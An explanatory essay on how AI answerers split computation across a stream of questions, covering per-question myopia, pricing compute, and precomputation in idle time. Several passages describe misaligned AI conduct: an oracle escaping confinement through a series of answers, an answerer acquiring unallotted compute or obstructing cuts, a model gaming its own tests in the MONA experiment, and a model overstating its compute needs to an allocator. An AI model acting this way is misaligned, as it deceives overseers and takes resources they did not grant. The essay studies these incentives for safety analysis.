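# Compute allocation across streams of questions and the incentive to stockpile computation

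## What does it mean for an answerer to treat each question on its own?

An answerer is an AI system that answers questions, such as a chatbot, a forecasting model, or a program that proves theorems on request. Answering takes computation (processor time and memory), and up to a point more computation produces a better answer. Most answerers receive a stream of questions, one after another, and know little or nothing about the later ones while working on the current one. An answerer can use all its computation on the current question, hold some back, or do work now that only later questions will need.

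An answerer is *myopic per question* if it chooses its answer, and how much computation to use, only to do well on the current question. If rₙ is its score on question n, it maximises the expected value of rₙ. An answerer has a *cross-question objective* if it also takes its scores on later questions into account. It then maximises the expected value of something like rₙ + w₁rₙ₊₁ + w₂rₙ₊₂ + …, where at least one weight w is above zero.

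A myopic answerer can remember and use everything it worked out for earlier questions. It is still myopic as long as it does nothing on the current question for the sake of later ones.

### Where the question came from

The distinction comes from AI safety. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed what they called an Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, oracles seemed fairly benign compared with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on their own goals.

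Question-answering systems were appealing partly for their narrow output channel and partly because they "can be constructed to lack long-term goals", as *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) put it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) had already made this a requirement for one of its designs, an oracle that may only pick from a list of answers its designers believe to be safe. The oracle's reward has to be episodic, meaning that the system should pursue the reward for its next output and not a state of the world after many questions. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but together let it escape its confinement.

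Neither paper is concerned with computation here, but an answerer with no stake in anything after its current answer has no use for spare processors next week. The same hope, if it holds, therefore also applies to stockpiling (keeping unspent budget, stored results or access to hardware for later questions).

Treating each question on its own, or per-question myopia, removes an answerer's incentives that come from later questions but leaves any that come from the present one. Everitt and colleagues showed that a system whose reward depends on correct predictions has an incentive to influence what it predicts. Even with a single question, a respected system that forecasts a company's bankruptcy may scare off investors and so make the forecast come true. A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) similarly worried that a powerful optimizer might gather computing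 resources just to get a single answer right.

### Steps, questions and episodes

An answerer usually takes more than one step to answer a question. A language model, for example, writes a fragment of a word at a time and may run searches or programs along the way. Short-sightedness can therefore apply to a single step or to the whole question.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines the per-step version. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, looks for the action that maximises the present reward plus the expected sum of later rewards in the episode (the period over which the designers add up reward). Myopic optimization ignores the later rewards, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero or a planning horizon of one step. An answerer that is myopic only per question still counts later rewards, but only up to the end of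 the question.

One of their experiments shows the difference between myopia per step and myopia per question. A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning across both steps, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made the coding step trivial. Optimizing each step on its own prevented this. The model that gamed its tests was not myopic per step, because it had learned to write tests that helped it in the later step. But this strategy affected only one programming problem, so it is compatible with myopia per question.

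In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger suspects that per-step myopia is easier to enforce than per-episode myopia, because an overseer only has to detect whether the model does any multi-step optimization. Per-episode myopia permits some multi-step optimization, so the overseer has to determine whether it extends beyond the episode. If Hubinger is right, this is a problem for any answerer that manages its own computation. A model that puts effort into an outline because it will reduce the computation needed for the rest of the answer is already planning over several steps, so only the harder check would be useful.

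Questions and episodes can come apart too. Armstrong and O'Rourke let an oracle answer m questions within a single episode and reward it with the sum of its m scores. As long as each score depends only on its own answer, maximising the sum and maximising every term separately lead to the same answers. Now give the m questions one pool of computation. A unit spent on the first question is missing from the second, and the sum and its terms start to recommend different things. (The span over which training in fact rewards consequences, the *incentivized episode*, may also run longer than the one the designers had in mind.)

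### Three links between questions

An objective that counts later questions therefore makes a difference only if the answerer's present work can affect them. Inside the system, it can do so in three ways.

The simplest case is a **shared budget**, where several questions draw on one pool of computation. Using a unit of computation on one question means giving up the accuracy it would have added on another.

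**Stored results** can also link questions. If the system has persistent memory (information it writes while handling one question and can read while handling another), a lemma it proved earlier can shorten a later proof, and an earlier mistake can carry over too.

**Training updates** are the least visible of the three. If developers keep training the model on its own answers, the update after one question changes the model that answers the next. *Non-myopia stories* points out that a system aiming to affect what happens after an update could do so by influencing the update, for instance by avoiding behaviour that training would otherwise reinforce.

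In *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski argues that whether training encourages a model to use this last link depends on the kind of training. Suppose a slightly worse answer to question n would make question n+1 much easier. In supervised learning, which corrects each answer against a known right one, the large gain on n+1 strengthens whatever parts of the network answered n+1 well. The parts that made n+1 easier get no special credit, and training still penalizes them for the worse answer on n. Over time, parts that don't worsen the answer to n should win out. Reinforcement learning explicitly credits earlier behaviour for later reward, so it can sustain giving a worse answer now to make a later question easier. Demski calls his intuitions very rough. He also allows for an exception, a model that has come to run its own optimization process, where all the credit goes to one coherent structure.

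Answers can also affect later questions from outside the system, by changing the world and therefore what people ask. Rubi and Johannes use this route to show that an oracle's incentives depend on the exact form of its cross-question objective. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total inaccuracy does best if people stop asking. Only the first has an obvious reason to keep computation ready for many future questions, so we can't predict what an answerer would do with a surplus just from knowing that it "counts later questions".

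### One hard question today, ten related ones tomorrow

Suppose an answerer has 100 units of computation for two days. It gets one hard question today, which it has a 5% chance of answering correctly with no computation, 85% with 40 units, and 90% with all 100. Tomorrow it gets ten related questions. A quick guess at each is right 60% of the time, and using 12 units on a question raises that to 80%. The answerer can also use 30 units today to work out a general method that doesn't help with today's question but reduces the computation needed for 80% accuracy on each of tomorrow's questions from 12 units to 3. The numbers are invented to illustrate a pattern, so their exact values don't matter.

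| What the answerer does | Today's question | Tomorrow's ten questions | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends all 100 units today | 0.90 | 10 × 0.60 | 6.90 |
| Spends 40 today and saves 60 | 0.85 | 5 × 0.80 + 5 × 0.60 | 7.85 |
| Spends 40 today and 30 on the method, saves 30 | 0.85 | 10 × 0.80 | 8.85 |
| Spends 40 today, saves 60 and obtains 60 more | 0.85 | 10 × 0.80 | 8.85 |

A myopic answerer with free use of the pool will choose the top row. The last 60 units add only five percentage points, but the answerer has no reason to save them. An answerer that maximises the total over both days, and has good reason to expect the ten questions, will choose one of the lower rows if it can.

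Dividing a budget, saving and investing are easy to confuse. *Dividing a budget* means setting shares among questions that have already arrived. If all eleven had arrived this morning, someone would have had to split the 100 units among them, but would not have needed to hold any back for unknown questions. *Saving* means leaving part of the budget unspent for questions still to come. *Investing* means spending now on work that will help with later answers, as the general method does. It carries a risk that saving avoids, because the 30 units are wasted if tomorrow's questions are about something else, while saved units can be used on any topic.

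*Securing compute* means acting to enlarge or protect the computation that will be available later, beyond what the answerer was allotted. The answerer might petition an operator, take capacity from another program, or obstruct a planned cut. Unlike dividing, saving and investing, securing changes limits that somebody else set. Yet the bottom two rows of the table tie at 8.85, so an objective that counts only right answers ranks devising a better method and obtaining 60 units that nobody granted equally. Any preference between them has to come from the downsides of each, the permissions, or a further term in the objective.

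### The system's objective and the model's

Reaching the 7.85 in the table doesn't require a model that takes tomorrow's question into account. Suppose the operator adds an allocator, a separate component that decides how much computation each question gets, and the allocator releases 40 units today and holds back 60. The model uses its whole allowance on today's question and would use more if it had more. The system as a whole saves computation even though the model is as myopic as before. Storage can have the same effect. If work on today's question produces a useful lemma and a cache keeps it, tomorrow's answers take less computation, even though the model did the work only to answer today's question.

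*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is *optimized* to do from what it *optimizes for*, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching itself. In machine learning, the training process selects a model by a criterion called the base objective. The resulting model may run its own search, using a criterion called the mesa-objective, which can differ from the base objective. Or the model may have no objective and just carry out heuristics that training happened to favour.

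Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour, so a record of answers that use little compute is weak evidence about how a model works. The allocator could have capped the model's compute, training that favoured short answers could have left a habit of brevity, or the model could be weighing later questions against the current one. These explanations predict much the same behaviour until circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may head for the red objects. Similarly, a model with a habit of brevity will probably keep giving brief answers when it has an opportunity to acquire more processors, whereas a model with a cross-question objective would have a reason to take the opportunity.

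Training a model with a short-sighted method doesn't guarantee that the model will be short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues say their method removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for multi-step schemes, but can't guarantee that the trained model has no such schemes. Rubi and Johannes thought myopia was a plausible default for oracles whose predictions don't affect later questions, but said the methods of the time could neither guarantee it nor test for it. A commenter asked why designers shouldn't simply use the default, and the reply was that no gradient pushes towards it. If the questions in training don't affect one another, a myopic model and a far-sighted one can score equally well.

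*Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a toy test in which myopic and non-myopic agents should behave differently. An agent can press a button that gives it +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. A myopic reward-maximiser should press it, so an agent that refrains appears to be giving up reward now to avoid the later penalty. The post acknowledges that this isn't conclusive, because the agent could be myopically pursuing the goal of not pressing the button.

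## Does sharing one compute budget force an answerer to care about later questions?

When questions share one pool of computation, some part of the system has to weigh them against each other or the total score will suffer. The answering model doesn't have to do this itself. Under fairly mild conditions, it can ignore every other question and still use the right amount of computation, as long as someone sets the right penalty for each unit of computation it uses.

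### Putting a price on computation

The problem is easiest to state when all the questions have already arrived. Each question x can get one of a few levels of effort. Level b costs C(b) units of computation and gives a probability Acc(x, b) of a right answer. With N questions and B units in total, the operator wants to choose levels b₁, …, b_N that

maximise Σ Acc(xᵢ, bᵢ), subject to Σ C(bᵢ) ≤ B.

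*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets up this problem for language models, using averages instead of totals. Only the budget connects the questions. Without it, each question would get the compute level at which the model is most accurate.

They use a standard method, Lagrangian relaxation, which drops the limit and charges for computation instead. Let λ (zero or more) be the price of one unit. Unspent units count in the allocation's favour at that price and overspent units count against it:

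L = Σ Acc(xᵢ, bᵢ) + λ(B − Σ C(bᵢ)) = Σ [Acc(xᵢ, bᵢ) − λC(bᵢ)] + λB.

The last term, λB, doesn't depend on the levels, and each square bracket contains only one question. So for a given λ, you can maximise L by handling each question x separately and picking the level b that maximises Acc(x, b) − λC(b).

Raising λ, the penalty per unit of compute, never makes a higher compute level more attractive, so it never increases total compute use. The operator can raise λ if the questions use too much compute and lower it if they use too little.

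Suppose each question gets the amount of compute that maximises its accuracy minus a penalty of λ per unit, and the total comes to exactly B. Then no other allocation within the budget has higher total accuracy. Another allocation can't have a higher total accuracy minus penalty, and its penalty is at most λB, which is the original allocation's penalty, so its accuracy can't be higher either.

Suppose three questions share 6 units of compute, and the levels use 1, 2 and 4 units. The table gives the accuracy at each level and, in brackets, that accuracy minus 0.05 per unit used.

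| | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (easy) | 0.90 (0.85) | 0.92 (0.82) | 0.93 (0.73) |
| Q2 (middling) | 0.40 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.50) | 0.80 (0.60) |
| Q3 (very hard) | 0.10 (0.05) | 0.12 (0.02) | 0.14 (−0.06) |

If Q1 comes first and gets as much compute as possible, it uses 4 units and leaves one each for Q2 and Q3. The expected number of right answers is then 0.93 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 1.43. An equal split of two units each gives 1.64. With a penalty of 0.05 per unit, Q1 and Q3 each get one unit and Q2 gets four, which uses the whole budget and gives 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.10 = 1.80.

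Any price between 0.02 and 0.10 gives the same result. Q1 and Q3 each gain 0.02 from a second unit, so neither gets one at a higher price. Q2 gains 0.20 from its last two units, or 0.10 per unit. At a price of 0.015, Q1 and Q3 would both get a second unit, and spending would reach 8 units. At 0.12, Q2 would get only two units, and the total would be 1.60 with two units idle.

### Where the concern for other questions sits

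To decide how much computation to use on Q1, the model needs only the charge of 0.05 per unit and an estimate of how much accuracy more computation would add. It needs no information about Q2 and Q3, not even that they exist. It stops after one unit because a second would add 0.02 to its accuracy and incur another charge of 0.05. If its score on each question is its accuracy minus the charge, it is myopic per question, but the system still does as well as a planner who had compared all three questions.

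A good value for the price λ reflects what a unit of compute could achieve on other questions, so whoever sets it has to know or guess something about those questions and the size of the pool. The allocator can therefore take later questions into account instead of the answerer. It could be a few lines of code that raise λ when compute use runs ahead of schedule. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, such a rule is optimized for total accuracy but doesn't itself optimize for anything.

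A model that is penalized for each unit of compute it uses need not care about other questions, even if the penalty was set for their sake. With the right penalty, it behaves like a model that maximizes the total score across questions, but the two respond differently when circumstances change. If the user withdraws Q2, the penalized model still stops after one unit on Q1 until somebody lowers the penalty, whereas the total-maximizing model would start using the spare units as soon as it learned of the withdrawal. If a fault deletes every unit that Q1 leaves unspent, the total-maximizing model has a reason to protect those units, but the penalized model doesn't, because losing them has no effect on its score on Q1.

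A shared budget can still lead designers to build the second kind of model. If they let the model draw freely on the pool and reward it for the total, it has to work out something like λ for itself and use less compute on Q1 to leave more for Q2. A myopic model that draws freely, with no penalty for using compute, gets a total of 1.43. The 0.37 shortfall is a reason for some part of the system to take the other questions into account, but sharing a budget doesn't determine which part.

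### Pricing samples from language models

Zhai and colleagues tested their method on 200 competition problems from the MATH benchmark with three language models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B), and on 200 easier problems from GSM8K with DeepSeek-V3 alone. At each compute level, the system sampled a set number of answers (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16) and returned the most common one. They collected 48 answers to every question to estimate the accuracy at each level, then searched for the penalty on compute that would bring the average to a target of 1.5, 2 or 3 samples per question.

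For DeepSeek-V3 on MATH, the marginal value of an extra sample was 0.057 at the smallest budget, 0.021 at the middle one and 0.008 at the largest. Even at the largest budget, the best allocation gave a single sample to between 63% and 69% of the MATH questions, depending on the model. These were mostly questions that the model would get right anyway or get wrong however often it tried. On GSM8K, the marginal value was zero at the two larger budgets, because the best allocation averaged fewer than 1.8 samples per question and the limit no longer mattered. When computation is plentiful, saving a sample on one question doesn't help with the others.

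A new question doesn't come with 48 answers, so Zhai and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the best level from 16 features that take little compute to calculate, such as the question's length, whether it contains fractions, and a rough measure of the model's uncertainty. With two samples for every MATH question, the three models answered 51.7%, 47.4% and 49.1% of questions correctly. When the classifier chose the levels, they answered 56.2%, 51.2% and 54.1% correctly and used slightly fewer samples.

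These gains of four to five points somewhat overstate the classifier's benefit. Majority voting works poorly with two samples because the second answer can tie with the first but can't outvote it, and DeepSeek-V3 did no better with two samples than with one. The headline relative improvement of 12.8% matches the result for Qwen2.5-7B at a target of three samples, where the uniform baseline used only two samples and the classifier averaged 2.58. Compared with random allocation, a fairer baseline that averaged 2.98 samples, the improvement is 7.6%.

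The classifier's scores also vary by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points between random data splits. Scores on forty held-out questions should vary much more, which suggests that the scores include questions from the classifier's training set. In a separate comparison on pooled data, the classifier chose the best level 82% of the time and scored 1.9 points below the best allocation.

How the finished system works is more relevant to who cares about later questions than the size of the gain is. The classifier takes one question and outputs one level. The price affects it only through the labels it trained on, and nothing in the running system represents any other question. A search before deployment did all the weighing between questions, so if the mix of questions changes, the classifier will keep allocating by the old price until someone retrains it.

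### When no price gives the best allocation

Zhai and colleagues overstate what the method can do. For any λ, the maximum of L is an upper limit on the accuracy of every allocation within the budget. The lowest of these limits is the *dual bound*, and the difference between it and the best achievable accuracy is the *duality gap*. They claim in their first proposition that this gap is always zero, so pricing solves the original problem exactly.

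A single-question example refutes this. Suppose the question's two levels use 1 and 3 units of compute and have accuracies of 0 and 1, and the budget is 2. The second level exceeds the budget, so the best fixed choice scores 0. The upper limit at price λ is the larger of 0 − λ and 1 − 3λ, plus 2λ, which simplifies to the larger of λ and 1 − λ. Its minimum is 0.5, at λ = 0.5, so the gap is 0.5.

Only randomizing closes the gap. If the operator chooses between the two levels by tossing a coin, the question uses 2 units of compute on average, with an average accuracy of 0.5. But half the time it uses 3 units, so this doesn't work if the budget is a hard limit.

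The proof is wrong to conclude that an optimal allocation never needs to mix levels. That step assumes every mixture lies between two other permitted allocations, but the budget limits which mixtures are permitted. In the example, the higher-compute level can have a probability of at most one half, and the optimum is exactly at that limit. Zhai and colleagues mix allocations at random in their own experiments when no single price meets the target.

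*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) classifies this allocation problem as a multiple-choice knapsack, which is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that solves every case exactly. The claim that a simple search over prices does this should therefore have looked suspicious.

The error hardly matters when there are many questions. The best mixed allocation needs to mix compute levels for at most one question, so giving that question the lower of its two levels loses at most one right answer in the whole batch. For 200 questions, that is at most half a percentage point of accuracy.

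When a batch is small and its questions use compute in lumps, sometimes no price produces the best allocation. Suppose the same three questions share 5 units instead of 6. At a price just below 0.10, they use 6 units, which is too many. At a price just above it, they use 4, for a total score of 1.60. Giving the leftover unit to Q1 or Q3 raises the total to 1.62, the best possible, but no price produces this allocation. Finding it requires noticing that Q2 can't use a single extra unit, so the right level for Q1 now depends on how many units Q2's levels require.

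A price on compute doesn't separate the questions here, but the model still doesn't have to care about Q2. The allocator can calculate how to split the budget and give each question a fixed allowance.

### Questions that arrive one at a time

In a stream, the right penalty per unit of compute on today's question depends on questions that nobody has seen yet. The answerer in the earlier example has 100 units of compute for two days. On today's question, its first 40 units add an average of 0.02 each to its chance of a right answer, and the other 60 add less than 0.001 each. Any penalty per unit between those two rates makes a myopic answerer stop at 40 and leave 60 for tomorrow.

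Whether the operator should charge such a price depends on what questions the operator expects later. The last 60 units are worth 0.05 of a right answer today. Tomorrow they would raise five of the ten expected questions from 60% to 80%, which is worth one right answer. Saving them is therefore worthwhile if the chance that those questions arrive is above 5%. If the operator is sure that nothing more is coming, the price should be zero. If twenty questions were coming that each needed only 6 units for the same improvement, a unit would be worth about 0.033 of a right answer tomorrow, and today's question should get nothing.

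This forecast has to be made, and the answering model may be best placed to make it, for instance because it can infer from the conversation what is likely to be asked next. Making the forecast wouldn't broaden the model's objective, because a model can predict the next question even if its objective doesn't include answering that question well.

Some systems allocate compute with very little forecasting. Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, treat allocation as a bandit problem, in which a learner divides its tries among several options and learns the value of each only by trying it. In the basic version, all the questions are available from the start. In each round, the system samples another answer to every open question, and a scorer grades it. The system stops working on a question once its best answer passes a threshold and spends the remaining budget on the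 others.

If one try at question x succeeds with probability Δₓ, this method needs roughly the sum of 1/Δₓ over all questions to solve every question, while an equal split needs roughly the number of questions times the largest 1/Δₓ. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 1/2 on 99 questions and 1/100 on one more. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this method then needs about 300 tries and an equal split needs about 10,000. The theorem assumes that the scorer is always correct.

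In practice the scoring model matters a lot. With Llama-3.1-8B and an average of 8 samples per question, the method raised the share of MATH-500 problems with at least one right answer among the samples by 11.1 points. But a user wants one answer, and when a scoring model had to choose it, accuracy rose by only 1.4 points at an average of 16 samples.

An answerer needs some concern for other questions to give up on an unsolved one, but not to stop once a question looks solved, because more samples wouldn't improve that answer anyway. Zuo and Zhu's streaming version, which has access to just the current question, provides for later questions only by capping the number of samples any question can get. With a cap of 16, a question that the model can never solve uses 16 samples, while one that it solves half the time uses about 2, so whoever sets the cap has to guess how many of each kind will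 come.

Zuo and Zhu plot the streaming version's results on MATH-500 without giving exact numbers. They describe its performance as comparable to the basic version's and still better than an equal split of compute. All the questions came from one benchmark, so this was a weak test of how the method handles a stream that suddenly gets harder.

### A stream in which the cost changes too

Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *ATEST*, tested a harder case by running a small language model, Phi-3-mini, on a graphics processor that it shared with another program. They gave the model 500 questions from each of four datasets, and all 500 questions in a run drew on one energy budget. The other program's load on the processor increased during the run, until the same four samples needed up to 4.1 times as much energy as at the start.

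Their default controller admits a question only if the predicted energy for one sample is no more than the remaining energy divided by the number of questions left. Otherwise it defers the question, which here means never answering it. After admitting a question, it keeps adding samples as long as energy remains and the expected gain per joule is at least a fixed threshold γ. The gain is the increase in the chance that the leading answer will stay in the lead.

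The second rule is equivalent to the Lagrangian rule, because requiring gain/energy ≥ γ is the same as requiring gain − γ × energy ≥ 0. In both, γ is the minimum gain required per joule, and it contains no information about any particular later question. The admission rule protects later questions more directly, but it requires knowing how many are still to come, which is unknown for most real streams.

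The default controller learns how much energy a sample uses while running. It never had to defer a question, and it stayed within the budget on all four datasets. On GSM8K, it averaged 2.09 samples per question on an idle processor and 1.00 under the heaviest load.

A controller that uses too much energy at the start can leave later questions unanswered, as happened with an alternative mode that relies on resource estimates made in advance. On the idle processor, this mode used about twice as much energy per GSM8K question as the default (124 joules against 61) and got more answers right, 68% against 60%. Under the heaviest load, it then left 53 of 125 questions unanswered. Counting those as wrong, it scored 44% in that phase, while the default scored 60%.

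Using too much energy was only part of the reason. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the same mode refused 23 questions and finished with 21% of its energy unused. It had overestimated how much energy the questions would use, so it refused them even though the budget was not at risk of running out.

Saving compute for times of scarcity may also lower accuracy if those times never come. In a separate run with no competing program, the default, which saves compute, scored 63.2% on GSM8K, and the alternative scored 68.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the difference is suggestive at best.

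In both modes, a separate numerical controller manages the budget and Phi-3-mini only produces samples. Kashaniyan and Jannesari also briefly describe an experiment in which a language model decided when to stop. Accuracy was similar, but this version exceeded the budget on three of the four datasets, by up to 6.2%, and used extra energy to make its decisions. This is some reason not to rely on a language model to enforce a hard budget, but it doesn't show whether the model's decisions took later questions into account.

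### A budget that the answerer can influence

The separation also depends on the answerer taking λ and the budget B as given. The bracketed terms in the Lagrangian can be optimized separately only because nothing the answerer does on one question changes λ or B for the others. If its work on Q1 can change λ or B for Q2, the questions are no longer independent.

Even a myopic answerer may then have a reason to interfere. At a price of 0.05, it can get at most 0.60 on Q2 after the charge, but at 0.01 it could get 0.76. If the allocator sets prices by asking the model how much more computation would help, the present question alone gives the model a reason to exaggerate. Fixed allowances have the same weakness, because a model can improve its answer to Q2 by overstating what it needs. An answerer with a cross-question objective has a further reason to exaggerate, because a larger pool would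 also help with every later question.

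## When is it worth computing for a question that has not been asked?

An answerer can save part of a compute budget for tomorrow, but idle processor time between questions is lost unless the system uses it on questions that may come later. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out how the system should use that time. He introduced this approach, which he called *continual computation*, in *Models of Continual Computation* (1997). The results below come mostly from his longer *Principles and applications of continual computation* (2001).

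His examples include a diagnostic program that works ahead while its user carries out a test, and a web browser that downloads pages while its user reads. Language-model agents now do something similar between messages, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls sleep-time compute.

### What idle time is worth

Horvitz defines idle time as the period from when the system finishes or suspends its latest problem until the next one arrives. Precomputation is work on possible future problems. The system assigns a probability pᵢ to problem i coming next, and might estimate this probability from past data or a model of its user.

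The *expected value of precomputation* (EVP) is the expected improvement in the system's future performance. If tᵢ seconds of advance work on problem i would be worth Gᵢ(tᵢ) once that problem arrived, then

EVP = Σ pᵢGᵢ(tᵢ), where the times tᵢ add up to no more than the idle time.

*EVP flux* is Horvitz's term for the rate at which EVP grows with computing time. For problem i, it is pᵢ times the growth rate of Gᵢ. If one more second would add 0.01 to the accuracy of an answer, and the question has a 30% chance of coming up, the flux is 0.003 per second.

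An answerer that is myopic per question has no incentive to compute for questions that have not been asked. It tries only to do well on the current question, so between questions it is indifferent among all uses of idle time, including doing nothing.

### The likeliest problem first

The simplest goal is to keep the next user waiting as little as possible. If problem i takes Tᵢ seconds to solve and the system has already put in tᵢ of them, the user waits for the rest:

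expected delay = Σ pᵢ(Tᵢ − tᵢ).

According to Horvitz's first theorem, the system should spend all its idle time on the most probable problem until it solves it, then move to the next most probable, and so on. The order does not depend on how long each problem takes.

The proof has three steps.

1. A second of work on an unfinished problem i shortens the wait by one second if problem i arrives, and otherwise by nothing. It therefore cuts the expected delay by pᵢ.
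2. Take any plan that spends a second on one problem while leaving a likelier one unfinished. Moving that second to the likelier problem cuts the expected delay further, by the difference between the two probabilities.
3. Keep making such moves until none remain. The result is the plan that goes through the problems in order of probability, so no other plan can have a lower expected delay.

Suppose three problems have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and take 10, 4 and 4 seconds to solve, and the system has 10 seconds of idle time.

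| Use of the idle time | Wait if the first arrives | Wait if the second arrives | Wait if the third arrives | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advance work | 10 s | 4 s | 4 s | 7.0 s |
| Likeliest problem first | 0 s | 4 s | 4 s | 2.0 s |
| Both short problems first | 8 s | 0 s | 0 s | 4.0 s |

Each plan has a 50% chance of having the right answer ready, but if the plan to finish the two short problems fails, the user waits 8 seconds instead of 4. That plan is therefore worse, even though it gets two answers ready instead of one.

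The system doesn't need to know how much idle time it has. If the next question arrives after only 4 seconds, the likeliest-first plan will have cut the expected delay to 5.0 seconds, while finishing the second problem would have cut it to 5.8. The system also doesn't need exact probabilities if it can rank the problems.

The theorem depends on half-finished work being useful. In *Investigations of Continual Computation*, Shahaf and Horvitz (2009) studied problems with hard deadlines, where a late answer is worth nothing. Suppose users will wait only 2 seconds for an answer to any of the same three problems. The first problem then needs 8 seconds of advance work and the others need 2 each. With 7 seconds of idle time, the likeliest-first plan puts all 7 into the first problem and falls one second short, so no answer can arrive on time. Preparing the two short problems instead gives a 50%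 chance of answering on time. The best choice now depends on how long each problem takes as well as how likely it is. This makes it a knapsack problem, where the aim is to fill a limited space with the items that have the highest total value.

### Beyond waiting time

Other goals change the quantity the system uses to rank problems, but the greedy rule often still applies. If each second of delay on problem i carries a penalty kᵢ, the system should rank problems by pᵢkᵢ. In the example, if the penalty per second is five times as large for the third problem as for the others, p₃k₃ is 1.0 and p₁k₁ is 0.5, so the system should work on the third problem first even though it is the least likely.

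Many methods keep improving their answer, but each second adds less than the one before. Horvitz proves that for such methods, the system should always work on the problem with the highest flux and switch as soon as another overtakes it. When the idle time runs out, all the partly finished problems have about the same flux. This common value is what one more second would be worth, so it plays the same role as the price of compute λ in a shared budget.

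The greedy rule can fail when returns increase instead of diminishing, for example when a problem yields nothing until the system has done a lot of groundwork. Whether to start such a problem depends on how long the idle time will last, so the system also needs to forecast that.

Computing during idle time also has the advantage that no user is waiting. Once a question has arrived, the system should stop when another second would improve the answer too little to justify the delay. Before the question arrives, that limit doesn't apply, so it can be worth refining the answer further. A system that follows this policy may do more computation for a question nobody has asked than for the same question asked without warning.

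Horvitz tested the idea on logs from the MSNBC news site. He used 95,000 moves between pages to estimate which page a reader would open next, and checked the estimates on another 6,000. Downloading about fifteen pages in advance gave a 50% chance that the next page was among them. At least fourteen of the fifteen didn't help with the next click, but this hardly matters if the connection would otherwise have been idle.

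### Leaving the current question unfinished

So far, preparing for later questions has taken nothing from the current one. But a system could also stop work on the current question early to get more time for preparation, a trade-off that Horvitz had already addressed in *Thinking Ahead* (1999). His 2001 paper gives a condition for when this is worthwhile. If V is the value of the best preparation the system can do in the idle time it expects, it should stop early when

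V(if it stops now) − V(if it finishes first) > u(finished answer) − u(present answer).

The left side is the value of the extra preparation and the right side is what the current answer loses.

Suppose the current answer is 85% likely to be right, and 6 more seconds of computation would raise that to 88%. One of the three problems from the table will arrive in exactly 10 seconds. If the system spends the 6 seconds on the current answer, it has 4 left to prepare for the next problem, which cuts the next user's expected wait by 2 seconds. If it stops now, it has 10 seconds to prepare, which cuts the wait by 5. If the designers value a second of waiting at 0.02 of a right answer, the 3 extra seconds saved are worth 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. Stopping lowers the current answer's chance of being right by 0.03, so the system should stop.

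Now suppose the next problem is 24 seconds away. Finishing the current answer still leaves 18 seconds, enough to solve all three problems, so stopping early gains nothing and the system should finish. The system therefore has a reason to cut the current answer short only when idle time is scarce.

A myopic answerer gives the left side no weight, so it always uses the 6 seconds. An answerer that multiplies the value of later questions by a weight w will stop early in this example if 0.06w is greater than 0.03, which means w is above one half. The designers might choose w without thinking of it as a decision about how well to answer today's user.

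Shahaf and Horvitz used a simulation to compare continual computation with a system that started work only when a task arrived. Each task was to refresh a stored copy of a web page, with probabilities taken from repeated crawls of real pages, and popular pages were worth more. Continual computation produced 10% to 30% more value most of the time, but at some points it did worse because it was working on future tasks instead of current ones. It did better when the idle periods between tasks were longer.

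### More than one question ahead

If the questions are independent and their probabilities stay the same, looking further ahead doesn't complicate the policy. The system keeps what it has computed and continues from there in the next idle period, so two idle periods work like one longer one.

When one question makes another more likely, the system has to consider a tree of possible sequences of questions. It should turn from the next question to a more distant one when a second of work is worth more there, which depends on how much idle time it will have between the two. For example, the best remaining work for the next question might save 0.2 seconds of expected delay per second of work, while a particular question is 90% likely to come after it. Each second spent on that later question now saves 0.9 seconds of expected delay if the system will have no idle time between the two questions,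 but saves nothing if it will have plenty of time to prepare later.

Horvitz adds that designers can discount the value of later results. If they count delay on the more distant question half as much, the saving of 0.9 becomes 0.45, which is still more than 0.2. With an 80% discount, it becomes 0.18, so the system keeps working on the next question. The discount factor therefore controls how far ahead a system prepares, even when its forecasts don't change.

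### What to keep when memory is limited

Preparation is useful only if the system keeps the results. Horvitz defines the value of keeping a result as the probability that its question will come up, multiplied by how much better the system would do with the result than without it. A result that the system could easily work out again in the time available is therefore worth little, even if its question is almost certain to come up.

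Results take up memory, so choosing which to keep is a knapsack problem. A simple rule is to keep the results with the most value per unit of memory. Suppose the system has 10 units of memory. Result A takes 6 units and saves an expected 3.3 seconds, while B and C take 5 units each and save 2.5 seconds each. The rule keeps A, which has the highest value per unit, and then has no room for B or C. Keeping B and C instead would have saved 5.0 seconds. Finding the best combination is hard in general, but Horvitz points to an approximation that uses the same ratio and always achieves at least half of the best possible value.

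If a partial result takes up as much memory as a complete one, its value per unit of memory is very low at first, and the system may keep deleting it before it becomes useful. Horvitz suggests that, when deciding what to delete, the system should value a partial result as if it were complete, which is the most it could be worth.

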